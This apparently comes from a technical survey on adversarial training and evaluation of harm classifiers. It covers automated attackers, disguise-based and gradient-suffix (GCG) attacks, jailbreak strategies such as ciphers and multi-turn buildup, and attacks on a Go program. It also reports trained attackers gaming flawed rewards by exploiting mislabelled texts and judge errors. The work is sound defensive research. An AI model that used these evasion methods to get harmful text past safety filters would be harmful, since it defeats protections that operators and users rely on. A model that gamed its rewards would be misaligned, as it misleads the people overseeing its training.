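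The attacker often found false positives, where a classifier had flagged a harmless text, rather than missed injuries. The reward was the same for both kinds of error, and false positives were probably much easier to produce. The attacker's output also became repetitive. Ziegler and colleagues moved on without collecting rigorous data, so this is weak evidence against automated attackers in general. They thought later attempts might do better.

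### Retraining the chatbot while the judge stays the same

Much of the work on automated attackers has aimed at chatbots. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used a classifier to pick out a chatbot's harmful replies. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes the options at that stage. Researchers could generate many attacks and keep the ones that worked, or go further and train the attacker on them. In 2023, Ge and colleagues published MART, which extended this to repeated rounds of retraining both the attacker and the chatbot.

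*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent system of this kind. In each round, the system runs several attack methods against a chatbot and tries different ways of retraining the chatbot on the successful attacks. It adopts a new version only if that version is safer, still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests.

Like the search by Perez and colleagues, these projects can't find harmful answers that their own judge misses, and the final test may miss them too. In *MAGIC* (2026), Qwen3Guard by default supplies the reward during training and then judges the results, so any kind of harm it misses would go undetected at both stages. The paper does compare some of Qwen3Guard's judgments with GPT-4o's.

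### DuoGuard

Some projects have retrained the classifier. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, DuoGuard, to recognise harmful text in English, French, German and Spanish. DuoGuard has half a billion parameters, and its attacker, a model without safety training, has 8 billion.

The researchers started with about 2.06 million labelled texts, 81% of them English. In each round, a language model, the attacker, writes eight new versions of a labelled text in a chosen language, and each version keeps the original's label. The researchers add the versions that the classifier gets wrong, both harmful and harmless, to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch. They also train the attacker to prefer versions that the classifier got wrong over those it got right.

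Deng and colleagues prove that an idealised form of this contest converges to an equilibrium. In it, the attacker's best reply to a given classifier is to write each text *x′* with a probability proportional to

*p*₀(*x′*) · (1 / *q*(*x′*))^(1/*β*),

where *p*₀(*x′*) is the probability that the attacker would have written the text before any training, and *q*(*x′*) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The number *β* sets how strongly training holds the attacker to its original habits.

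If *β* is 1 and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of only 1%, the attacker becomes at most 100 times as likely to write that text. A text it originally wrote once in a billion attempts would still appear at most once in ten million. The result therefore gives very little weight to attacks that the original attacker was unlikely to write, so the paper is too generous in interpreting the equilibrium as the classifier doing its best to detect all possible harmful inputs. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct and that both sides can adopt any probability distribution, which real neural networks can't do.

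DuoGuard had an average F1 score of 74.9 out of 100 on six English test sets. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, averaged 63.4 with 8 billion parameters and 45.2 with 1 billion. On one test of toxic text, DuoGuard scored 91.7 and no rival scored above 54.6. But the larger Llama Guard 3 scored higher than DuoGuard on OpenAI's moderation test (79.0 to 70.8) and on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous.

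These comparisons don't show how much the loop contributed, because the rival classifiers had different training data. A better test is to compare DuoGuard with its own earlier versions. After the first round, it improved in all three languages other than English, especially Spanish and German. By the second round, its performance was similar across those three languages and closer to its performance in English. Spanish and German each made up only about 5% of the original texts, but the loop adds texts where the classifier makes mistakes, so they made up 24% and 35% of the new ones.

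Some of this improvement may have come from training on more Spanish and German text, which ordinary translation could also have supplied. The results are F1 scores, so they don't show how the false positive rate changed or how much longer an attacker would need to beat the retrained classifier.

The cases found were at least useful for training more than one classifier. Deng and colleagues used the same data to train a model three times as large and another from a different family. Both scored slightly higher in English than the original, at 76.2 and 75.7.

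### An attacker that exploited the labels

Ilin and colleagues at Apple tried two ways of producing hard examples for their small classifier, and found out what can happen when a text's label is based on the attacker's instructions.

In one of two experiments, researchers selected existing texts on which the classifier's error was above average, leaving out the fifth with the highest error as probable labelling mistakes. They trained a generator on the selected texts, had it write 10,000 new ones and retrained the classifier on those. In the other experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward the generator directly for the classifier's error.

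At first neither method helped much, which surprised the researchers. When they read the generated texts, they found that the rewarded generator was writing unsafe text where it should have written safe text, and vice versa. These texts were therefore recorded with the wrong labels. When the classifier judged one correctly, it was marked wrong, and the generator earned a high reward without finding any weakness in the classifier.

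The table gives results for the other method on three test sets that contain both harmful and harmless texts. AUPR summarises performance across all thresholds.

| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | AUPR before | AUPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.595 | 0.615 | 0.704 | 0.751 |
| ToxicChat | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| WildGuard | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.914 |

The researchers mainly wanted to improve the classifier's performance on ToxicChat, but its F1 score there fell sharply. However, its AUPR rose, so it had become better at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones. The threshold may have been wrong for the new scores, in which case adjusting it would have recovered some of the lost F1.

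In a separate experiment, Ilin and colleagues removed training examples that looked mislabelled and added no new ones. F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat and from 0.83 to 0.87 on WildGuard. On these two tests, this helped at least as much as adding 10,000 machine-written examples. *CHILLGuard* (2026) trains a classifier for Chinese text over three iterations and sorts the generated texts by difficulty, based partly on a quality score for each text.

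### Fresh attacks, old attacks and disguised harmless requests

Qi and colleagues tested more directly whether the loop is worthwhile. They used their attacker to retrain Qwen3Guard and called the result DARWIN-Guard. The attacker adapts through a list of disguises rather than through training. The list grew from 50 to 200 over the experiment, and the attacker learns which disguises to combine after a failed attempt. The system adds new disguises from outside sources, creates variations on old ones, and keeps those that work well enough in a trial.

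For each request in the training data, the attacker tries disguises until the classifier gets one wrong or the attempts run out. The classifier then trains on both the disguised request and the original. The researchers also trained four other versions with the same budget and number of examples, and tested them all on nine collections of harmful requests.

| Training | Harmful requests caught, on average |
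|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard before retraining | 84.7% |
| One batch of attacks, written in advance with 200 disguises | 89.6% |
| Fresh attacks on the current classifier, 100 disguises | 90.3% |
| Fresh attacks on the current classifier, 200 disguises | 92.5% |
| Growing list that ignores the current classifier's responses | 91.7% |
| Growing list that adapts to the current classifier | 95.0% |

Almost half of the total gain came from a single batch of attacks that anyone could write once and reuse. Attacking the current classifier with the same 200 disguises added 2.9 percentage points, and letting the list grow in response to the classifier added another 2.5. The loop seems to help, but a developer could still get much of the benefit without it. The table covers only harmful requests, so a version that blocked more requests of every kind would also score better.

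The researchers kept some types of attack out of training for testing. These succeeded 54% of the time against the classifier from the 50-disguise stage and 26% of the time against the one from the 200-disguise stage. When the list stayed at 50 disguises throughout, the rate was still 49%, so more varied training attacks apparently helped the classifier catch unfamiliar ones.

Newer attackers also beat older classifiers. The attacker with 150 disguises succeeded 84% of the time against the classifier from the 50-disguise stage. A classifier may therefore lose its advantage fairly quickly once developers stop updating it.

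The attacker disguised harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so an elaborate format wasn't in itself a sign of harm. The clearest result, shown in the table, is how leaving out the disguised harmless requests affected false positives. PIQA contains everyday questions about physical objects, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Training data | PIQA questions passed | JBB-Benign requests passed |
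|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests, both disguised | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Harmless requests left undisguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless requests | 58.2% | 25.0% |

The classifier trained only on harmful requests blocked about two in five ordinary questions. It also caught more harmful requests, so it would have scored best of the three on a test that counted only misses. Dinan and colleagues had a milder version of this problem when their workers searched only for offensive messages. An automated attacker can produce harmful examples much faster than people can, so training with one requires a matching supply of harmless examples.

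### Apparent successes that weren't

In the reward integrity study, Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia trained an attacker against a financial chatbot and the filters around it. In early evaluations, they checked the attacker's apparent successes by hand and found fewer real ones than the reward had indicated.

Some causes of false successes had little to do with language. A filter might be unavailable, or it might let everything through when it failed. The judge might also count a proper refusal as a success. The researchers now give empty replies and unreadable verdicts the worst possible score and exclude them from training. They don't say how many false successes came from outages.

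A few errors can have a large effect because of how the training compares attacks. The attacker writes 12 attacks for each goal, and each receives a reward *r* between 0 and 1. Training then reinforces or discourages an attack according to

*A* = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation + 0.1),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the 12 attacks. Suppose that the filters properly stop all 12, but the judge mistakenly gives one of them full marks. That attack gets a value of about 2.4, and the other eleven get about −0.2. The only thing the attacker learns from this goal is to repeat the judge's mistake. The better the filters are, the more often this will happen, because there are fewer real successes to compete with.

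Liu and colleagues studied two checks. One was for a task in which the attacker had to get a specific piece of personal information, such as a phone number, past a detector. An attacker could appear to succeed by leaving the number out or changing a digit, but then the detector was right to find nothing. The training loop already looked for an exact match, though that test can reject a valid disguise that uses unusual characters.

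One experiment used 800 cases to compare more flexible ways of checking whether attacks contained the information. An earlier model-based check had accepted 13.5% of the attacks that lacked it and rejected 11.0% of those that contained it. TypeSafe Jev reduced these error rates to 2.5% and 3.0%, and Opus 4.8 reduced them to 3.0% and 3.5%.

The other check covered attacks that were meant to make the chatbot break one policy but made it break another. The judge may still count these as successes. The researchers picked out 274 cases that Opus had counted as successes even though its explanation suggested a different problem. One researcher read them all and confirmed that the attack had missed its goal every time. Jev rejected 223, or 81%.

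However, Jev also failed to recognise a third of the successes that Opus had credited in a larger set of records. Some of those may have been Opus's mistakes too, but nobody had checked the whole set by hand. After training on Opus's verdicts, a small model called Laya agreed with Opus 92% of the time, up from 53%. The researchers didn't test Laya on the 274 false successes, so it may have learned Opus's errors too.

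Liu and colleagues tested both checks only on recorded cases. They didn't train an attacker with the improved judges, so we don't know whether doing so would have produced better attacks. They also chose the 274 cases for looking suspicious, so the number doesn't measure how common such errors are.

### Attackers that repeat themselves

When one trick succeeds often, reinforcement learning makes the attacker write more and more variations of it until it produces little else, which researchers call mode collapse. This happened to Redwood's attacker. It also happened quickly to the generator used by Ilin and colleagues when they tried less constrained training methods and the rewards didn't vary enough. A classifier learns little from repeated copies of an attack, as with the templates that Vidgen and colleagues had to ban.

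DuoGuard and the bank's system both take the common precaution of penalising the attacker for moving too far from its original behaviour. This keeps its writing varied but also limits it to attacks it was already reasonably likely to write. The bank's system also removes near-duplicates before training, but Liu and colleagues point out that this doesn't stop the system from returning to the same goals, or one successful tactic from crowding out the others.

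According to Padmakumar and colleagues, Ge and others have changed the reward to encourage variety. Padmakumar's team instead varies the attacker's instructions. For each goal, a large model lists specific examples and ways of disguising a request, and the researchers combine these into different prompts. They produced 36,220 prompts for training. The trained attacker did better than the untrained one even on goals that weren't used in training.

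Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) thought attacks lacked variety because most systems start by rewriting a fixed set of harmful requests. In *AutoRed*, they instead gave the attacker descriptions of imaginary people and had it write from each person's point of view. Their 820 strongest prompts drew harmful answers from GPT-4o 82% of the time and from Claude 3.5 44% of the time. The best of the other methods they tested reached 75% and 10%. The targets were again chatbots, and a classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers.

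It is hard to tell whether such methods find more kinds of weakness. Padmakumar and colleagues measure variety by how similar the attacks are in meaning, and Diao and colleagues plot theirs on a map of meanings. But the subject of a request doesn't determine which trick it relies on, so a hundred requests on different subjects could all use the same one. The important question for retraining is whether a classifier that learns from some of the attacks would then catch the rest. Researchers could test this by training the classifier on half of the attacks found and counting how many of the other half it still misses.

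## Whether retraining protects against attacks it did not include

Developers can retrain a harm classifier only on attacks that someone has found, but once in use it also needs to catch others, including types nobody has thought of. A team can't check that its attacks cover every type of case the classifier misses, but it can leave some types out of training and test the retrained classifier on them.

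### Replayed, held-out and fresh attacks

Suppose the developers of the invented messaging service have collected three types of missed threat: veiled threats, threats with misspelled words and threats written as jokes. In a held-out-attack test, they would retrain the classifier on the first two types and test it on the jokes. If it catches many more of the jokes than before at the same false positive rate, it has learned something that applies beyond the attacks in its training data. How much this proves depends on how different the jokes are from the other two types, and the developers decide how to sort threats into types.

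A test that takes less work is to replay the texts that beat the old classifier. This makes almost any retrained classifier look good, because the old one missed all of those texts by definition. The attacker also gets no chance to respond. If the new classifier catches 90% of all the ways to reword a threat, it will catch about 90% of the replayed texts. But if its mistakes are independent, an attacker who can try ten rewordings has a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9^10), and a 96% chance with thirty.

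The most demanding test lets attackers search for new cases that the retrained classifier misses. Researchers can combine this with a held-out test by attacking the retrained classifier directly with a type of attack that retraining did not include.

### Adding nonsense to a text

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind on classifiers built from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). The six tasks were recognising spam, telling whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, picking the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords matched, and saying which of two words was longer.

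All the attacks added a short string of meaningless text. The strongest, GCG, uses the classifier's gradients to find promising replacements for parts of the string. BEAST builds a string piece by piece and keeps the versions that raise the classifier's error most. The simplest attack tries random strings. The added string doesn't change what the rest of the text means, so the correct label stays the same. The researchers confirmed this on samples where the task didn't guarantee it. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, so the success rates include both missed cases and false positives.

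In each round of adversarial training, the researchers attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool and retrained the classifier on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds, and to below 5% after further rounds. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

The researchers then changed the attack:

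| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, string at the end | The same attack, run for twice as long | Protection carried over at every model size |
| GCG, string at the end | BEAST, string at the end | Protection carried over at every model size |
| Random strings at the end | GCG, string at the end | Success fell from over 95% to under 75% on small models, and by less on large ones |
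| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string nine-tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, and small ones less |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No model size was reliably protected |

The attack in the last row differs from the one the classifiers had trained against only in where the string is placed. The classifiers may have just learned to discount strange text near the end, much as Redwood's classifier was suspected of learning the style of its attacks. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once because it was expensive, but the result suggests that a classifier's success against a second attack may depend on how closely that attack resembles the first.

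They also measured whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computation. An attacker's success rate *ρ* rose smoothly with the computation *κ* spent on an attack, and Howe and colleagues interpret the curves with a formula equivalent to

*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) = *c* · *κ*^*a*,

where *c* and *a* are constants that depend on the classifier and the attack. If *a* were 0.5, spending a hundred times as much would multiply the odds of success by ten and raise a success rate of 1% to about 9%. Retraining lowered these curves but didn't stop them from rising.

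For each model size, the researchers then measured how much computation an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time as adversarial training continued. When the defender doubled the computation used for training, the attacker could maintain that success rate by less than doubling theirs. The attacker had this advantage at every size studied, and the defender did even worse when the attack differed from the one used in training. The advantage shrank as models got larger, however. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it, but nobody has trained one large enough to check.

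The comparison favors the attacker in some ways. It sets the resources needed to train a classifier once against those needed to attack a single text, but a real attacker would have to repeat the attack for each new text or find one that works on many. GCG also requires access to the classifier's internals, which few attackers of a private filter have.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. GCG succeeded more often against a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same level of protection, but they used more computation overall. This supports Ziegler's expectation that larger models would learn more from each adversarial example. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures the computation needed to attack chatbots, also finds that the benefits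 of size vary with the type of attack.

### Nine rounds of retraining a Go program

In the board game Go, the rules determine whether an attack succeeded, whereas text experiments often leave room for argument about whether a successful attack was really harmful. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) studied KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though amateurs could defeat the attacker. It won by luring KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, which KataGo failed to detect was about to be captured.

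KataGo's developer began adding positions with such rings to its training in December 2022. The version from the end of 2023 never lost to the original attacker, so the problem would have looked solved in a test that replayed the old attack. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the new version, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The extra training used 8% as much computation as the defence had, and the attacker won with a slight variation on its old strategy.

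The researchers then ran nine rounds of their own. In each round, they retrained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its results against that attacker stopped improving. They then trained the attacker against the new version. With a moderate amount of search before each move, KataGo learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time. The final version could also beat all the earlier attackers.

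The final version of KataGo still lost to new attacks after retraining. The table shows how often two attackers beat it, depending on how far it searched before each move. One was the attacker from the last round. The other started from an early version of the original attacker and then trained only against the final KataGo.

| Attacker | KataGo's search per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
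| Last-round attacker | 65,536 steps | 42% |
| Separately trained attacker | 512 steps | 81% |
| Separately trained attacker | 4,096 steps | 4% |

The separately trained attacker used less than 5% as much computation as KataGo had. However, it won only 4% of games at the longer search, while the original attacker had won 97% against the unprotected program at the same setting. Retraining had therefore made some attacks considerably harder, at least when KataGo could search for longer.

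Nearly all the reliable attacks still used a ring of stones, and differed mainly in the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, who can learn the defence quickly, but KataGo seemed to learn each variation separately. More rounds might have helped, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as retraining KataGo to resist them.

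Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should be easier to defend than most tasks. The program is already superhuman, the rules limit what an attacker can do, and playing well in general does not obviously conflict with resisting attacks. They argue that if retraining fails even in Go, open-ended applications will probably be harder still to defend.

But a Go program is also harder to defend than a harm classifier in some ways. KataGo has to choose good moves throughout a game while its opponent steers it towards trouble, whereas a classifier usually makes a single judgment. KataGo also can't refuse to play a suspicious position, while a filter's operator can block anything doubtful and accept more false positives. KataGo's attacker could query its network on any position and train for the equivalent of about 1,400 days on one graphics processor. Few people trying to get a threat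 past a filter would have that access or patience. The win rates are a poor guide to how often a harm classifier would fail, but the gap between old and new attackers is good reason to distrust replay tests.

KataGo also stayed fixed while each attacker trained against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defence during that training, so that attackers aren't learning to exploit a fixed system.

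### Retraining on one example of a new attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested an approach in which operators watch for new jailbreaks, meaning tricks that get a chatbot to answer harmful requests, and retrain their classifier soon after one appears. Some attacks will succeed at first, but the aim is to stop them from working for long.

The researchers used six jailbreak strategies, such as putting a request into code or building up to it over several messages. The classifier, Llama Guard 2, screened requests to three chatbots. For each strategy, the researchers took one successful example and had a language model write many imitations that asked for different harmful things. They retrained the classifier on these imitations and on harmless messages, then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same.

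Retraining reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and that of variants the classifier hadn't trained on by 93.6%. The researchers call these variants "out-of-distribution", but they were fairly similar to the training attacks. For example, if a training attack used a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, the variant might use Morse code. Since the training data included all six strategies, the experiment doesn't show whether retraining protects against a new one.

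Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When the researchers repeated the original examples without imitations, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both kinds of test. With 1,000 attempts at imitation per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. A simpler defence that searched for patterns in the text also did well on the original strategies after one example, but its performance dropped much more on the variants.

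After retraining, the classifier refused only slightly more of the ordinary messages it was tested on. These messages came from a collection of real conversations with inappropriate content removed, so they may have included few harmless requests that looked like attacks. Harmless questions written in code, like the disguised requests Qi and colleagues used, would better test whether retraining makes the classifier refuse harmless messages.

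Peng and colleagues tested the retrained classifier on prepared sets of attacks, so no attacker was searching for its weaknesses. They warn that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to exploit it. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) found that retraining reduced a classifier's misses on held-out attack families from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%. However, a new search for attacks against the retrained classifier still got 47 of 50 harmful texts past it.

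Responding quickly also requires operators to notice that an attack has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check can catch harmful answers after users have received them. Detecting them late may be enough when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs many answers to do serious harm. It wouldn't meet the standard of high-stakes reliability, because the first successful attack might be catastrophic.

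### Attacking the classifier's internal representations

All of these methods need an actual attack for the model to learn from. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds on Christiano's suggestion that an adversary could describe a dangerous situation without constructing it. Latent adversarial training makes this idea more practical by letting the adversary change the model's internal activations directly, without finding text that would produce the same change.

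A neural network passes a text through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers. Suppose one number in a threat classifier rises whenever a message mentions a weapon. An attacker might need hours to find a threat that keeps this number low, but a program with access to the network can lower it directly. Training then pushes the later layers to recognise the threat from other signs.

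Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*) ].

This is almost the same as the objective for images, and *θ*, *L* and *y* keep their meanings. The function *f* is the early layers, which turn the text *x* into internal numbers, and *g* is the later layers, which turn those numbers into a verdict. The adversary adds its change *δ* to the numbers *f* produces, so a program can find an effective change by following the gradient, which it can't do directly with words.

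Some changes to the model's internal representations may not match any text a person could write. Training on them could help the model resist attacks nobody has found, but it could also be wasted on situations that never arise. If a change is too large, it may even turn the representation of a threat into that of a harmless message, making the label wrong. The limit *ε* is meant to prevent this, but there is no simple way to tell how large a change can be without removing the harm.

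Latent adversarial training worked best on images. Casper and colleagues tested an image classifier on 18 types of attack not used in training. Latent adversarial training improved the best available trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on attacked ones 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. In some cases, ordinary adversarial training made the classifier more vulnerable to these attacks.

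The researchers also tested the method on a harm classifier. They took the same kind of model that Redwood had used, trained it on Redwood's ordinary injury data, and tested it on texts that Redwood's contractors had written to defeat classifiers. None of these attacks appeared in training. They compared changes to an early internal layer with changes to the numbers that represent the input words.

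The advantage of latent training was much smaller here, at 1.1% by the same kind of trade-off comparison. Latent training did best when the researchers gave similar weight to ordinary texts and attacks, but it wasn't better in every case. Casper and colleagues scored the classifiers by how well they ranked injurious texts above harmless ones across all thresholds. A better overall ranking doesn't necessarily mean fewer misses at the very strict threshold Redwood used. The experiment also didn't measure how long a new attacker would need.

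It also didn't include a classifier trained on real attack texts, so it can't show whether internal changes could replace those texts. Internal changes might still be a useful addition because they take much less effort to find. Tseng and colleagues suggest latent adversarial training as one way to reduce the effort of finding attacks in Go, and Howe and colleagues think it might help the defender gain more from extra computation. Neither group tried it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that directs the internal changes at particular harmful behaviours, but it is about how chatbots refuse requests. For harm classifiers, the evidence is still mainly the small improvement on Redwood's injury data.

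## Estimating failures too rare to count

To estimate how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, an operator has to draw texts at random and count the misses. A good classifier may miss only two or three in 100,000 texts, or none. Even counts this small give some information about the failure rate. Several newer methods try to estimate the rate of failures too rare to count, but researchers have mostly tested them on language models rather than harm classifiers.

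### What two misses, or none, can show

Suppose a reviewer at the invented messaging service reads *n* randomly chosen messages that the classifier passed and finds no threats. If a fraction *p* of all passed messages are threats, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 messages without a threat, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000.

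At the service's middle threshold, the true rate was one in 49,000, about fifteen times lower than that bound. To show that the rate was no higher than this, she would have to read 147,000 messages without finding a threat. But at that rate she would expect to find three, and would have only a 5% chance of finding none. A test of this kind is therefore likely to confirm a limit only if the classifier's true rate is well below it.

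When there are a few misses, an exact interval replaces the rule of three. Most of the injury classifiers that Ziegler and colleagues trained missed 2 of 2,447 injurious texts, or 0.08%. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.01% to 0.30%. At the upper end, a test of this size would produce two or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time, and at the lower end it would produce two or more only 2.5% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with miss rates that differ by a factor of 30. For the classifier with three misses, the interval runs from 0.03% to 0.36%, so it overlaps almost completely with the interval for two misses.

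Both calculations assume that the texts are independent and come from the same source as the texts in deployment. Neither allows for attackers.

### Weighting the misses of a filter that redraws

The miss rate on a test set isn't the failure rate of the whole injury system, because the system kept drawing sentences until the classifier accepted one. For a story opening *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the classifier accepts a random draft, and *b*(*x*) the chance that a draft is injurious and the classifier accepts it anyway. The system outputs an injury on its *k*th draft if it rejects the first *k* − 1 and then accepts an injurious one, which has probability (1 − *a*(*x*))^(*k*−1) · *b*(*x*). Adding this up over all *k* gives

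*b*(*x*) / *a*(*x*).

The classifier accepts almost every draft that follows a calm opening, so *a*(*x*) is close to 1 and dividing by it barely changes the estimate. For a violent opening where the classifier accepts only one draft in ten, a 0.1% chance of a missed injury per draft becomes a 1% chance per finished story.

The test set had one draft for each opening, so simply counting misses would estimate the average of *b*(*x*) instead of the average of *b*(*x*) / *a*(*x*). Ziegler and colleagues corrected this by giving each text a weight of 1 / *a*(*x*), with *a*(*x*) estimated from 100 further drafts. Their failure rate is the total weight of the missed injuries divided by the total weight of all the accepted texts. (The formula as printed sums over the whole test set. It has to run over accepted texts only, since otherwise it would count every injury that the classifier blocked as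 a failure.)

| Classifier | Estimated failures per 100,000 outputs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.0 | 0–7.0 |
| Plus unaided attacks | 4.9 | 0–10.0 |
| Plus paraphrases | 3.4 | 0–8.0 |
| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 2.2 | 0–5.6 |

The weights of the accepted texts should add up to roughly the number of openings, about 100,000. The baseline's two misses must therefore have had a combined weight of about 3.0, and the last classifier's two misses a combined weight of about 2.2. The apparent improvement comes entirely from which two texts each classifier happened to miss.

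The intervals come from a bootstrap, which draws new test sets of the same size from the original, with repetition, and recalculates the rate each time. About one in seven of these sets will contain neither of the two misses, so the intervals start at zero, even though the true rate can't be zero because the classifiers did miss injuries. The upper ends are probably too low as well, as Ziegler and colleagues warn. A weight could be as high as 100, for an opening where the classifier accepts one draft in 100. A single missed injury with that weight would have raised the baseline's estimate from 3 to about 103 per 100,000, and a bootstrap can't account for texts that weren't in the original test set.

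### The price of detecting an improvement

Suppose retraining really did halve the failure rate, from 3.0 to 1.5 in 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

texts for each classifier, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates before and after. The number 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the chance of detection. For these rates, *n* is 1.57 million. The developer would then expect about 47 failures from the old classifier and 24 from the new one, a large enough difference to stand out from chance.

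The injury project paid about $0.33 for each label:

| True fall in failures per 100,000 | Labelled texts per classifier | Cost per classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 2.2 | 6.4 million | $2.1 million |
| 3.0 to 1.5 | 1.6 million | $520,000 |
| 3.0 to 0.3 | 360,000 | $120,000 |

The project's test had 100,033 texts, so it could have detected only a much larger change. Unequal weights would raise these numbers further.

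To compare two classifiers, researchers can run both on the same texts and have people label only the texts on which the classifiers disagree, since the rest can't show a difference between them. This could save most of the money, because generating and scoring millions of texts costs far less than labelling them. It would show which classifier misses more, but not how often either one fails.

Estimating such rare failures also requires very accurate labels. The last classifier accepted roughly 73,000 harmless test texts. If labellers had wrongly called one in 10,000 of those injurious, they would have added about seven false misses to the two on record. Having at least two people label each text made such errors less likely.

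### Attack time as a rate

Measuring attacker effort is cheaper, because attackers look for failures deliberately. The simplest model assumes that an attacker finds missed cases at a constant average rate, one every *T* hours, regardless of what has happened before. The chance of at least one find in *t* hours is then

1 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time that contractors spent attacking each classifier by the number of successful attacks, which is the natural estimate of *T* under this model. The estimate for their last classifier was 26 minutes. At that rate, an eight-hour day of attacks would produce about 18 successes on average, and the chance of no successes would be around one in 100 million.

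A defender might reasonably want instead a classifier that gives a full day's attack only a 1% chance of finding a missed case. This requires *T* to be about 800 hours, which is 1,800 times as long as 26 minutes, or nearly eleven more doublings. All of the project's adversarial training had achieved one doubling. By the rule of three, showing that a classifier had reached this level would require attackers to spend about 2,400 hours, or 300 working days, without finding any missed cases.

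The rate is unlikely to stay constant, however. An attacker who discovers a trick that works can reuse it, so the first failure may take days to find and the next ten only an hour. An attacker who runs out of ideas slows down, as in Christiano's illustration, where each failure takes twice as long to find as the one before.

Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose one person in ten finds a missed case every hour and the other nine never find any. The group averages one find per ten hours of work, so the model gives a randomly chosen person a 55% chance of success in an eight-hour day, when the real chance is about 10%. But an organisation facing thousands of attackers should care about the skilled tenth, who will each succeed almost every day, and the group average understates their success rate.

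The rate also depends on which failures are counted. The 26-minute figure comes mostly from subtle or debatable injuries, so a flagrant one may take longer to find. A better tool or an unfamiliar tactic would also change the time.

### Kinds of failure not yet found

Developers who have collected many missed cases may want to know whether the attackers are still finding new kinds. Good-Turing estimation, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, answers this from the number of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose an attacker has found 200 missed threats, and the developers sort them into types according to the trick each one uses. If 30 of the types have appeared only once, the chance that the next find belongs to a new type is about

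30 / 200 = 15%.

The reason is that a find picked at random from the 200 has a 30 in 200 chance of being the only one of its type, and so of being new compared with the other 199. If the finds are independent draws from the same source, the next one should have nearly the same chance of being new.

The estimate applies only to what this attacker would find next, so it doesn't measure how many harmful texts in ordinary use belong to unknown types. Suppose Redwood's contractors had produced 200 texts using only their timer trick and poetic descriptions of blood. No type would have appeared just once, so the estimated chance of a new type would have been zero, even though a person with different tactics could have found one quickly.

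The estimate also depends on how finely the developers divide the types. If they treated every new wording as a separate type, nearly every find would be new. The method assumes that finds are independent, but attackers return to whatever worked last time. Retraining the classifier also changes what there is to find. Good-Turing estimation is most useful for deciding when to stop collecting one kind of attack. When the estimate gets close to zero, more attacks of that kind will do little to improve the classifier.

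### Splitting a rare event into steps

Adaptive multilevel splitting makes use of how close each sample comes to a failure, not only of whether it is one. It works as follows:

1. Draw perhaps 1,000 inputs from the ordinary distribution and score each by how close it comes to a failure.
2. Find the score that only the top tenth reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again, then alter each copy at random. Reject any change that takes it back below that score, and accept the others at rates that keep common inputs common and unusual ones unusual.
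4. Repeat with a higher score each time until a good share of the inputs are failures, then multiply the fractions together.

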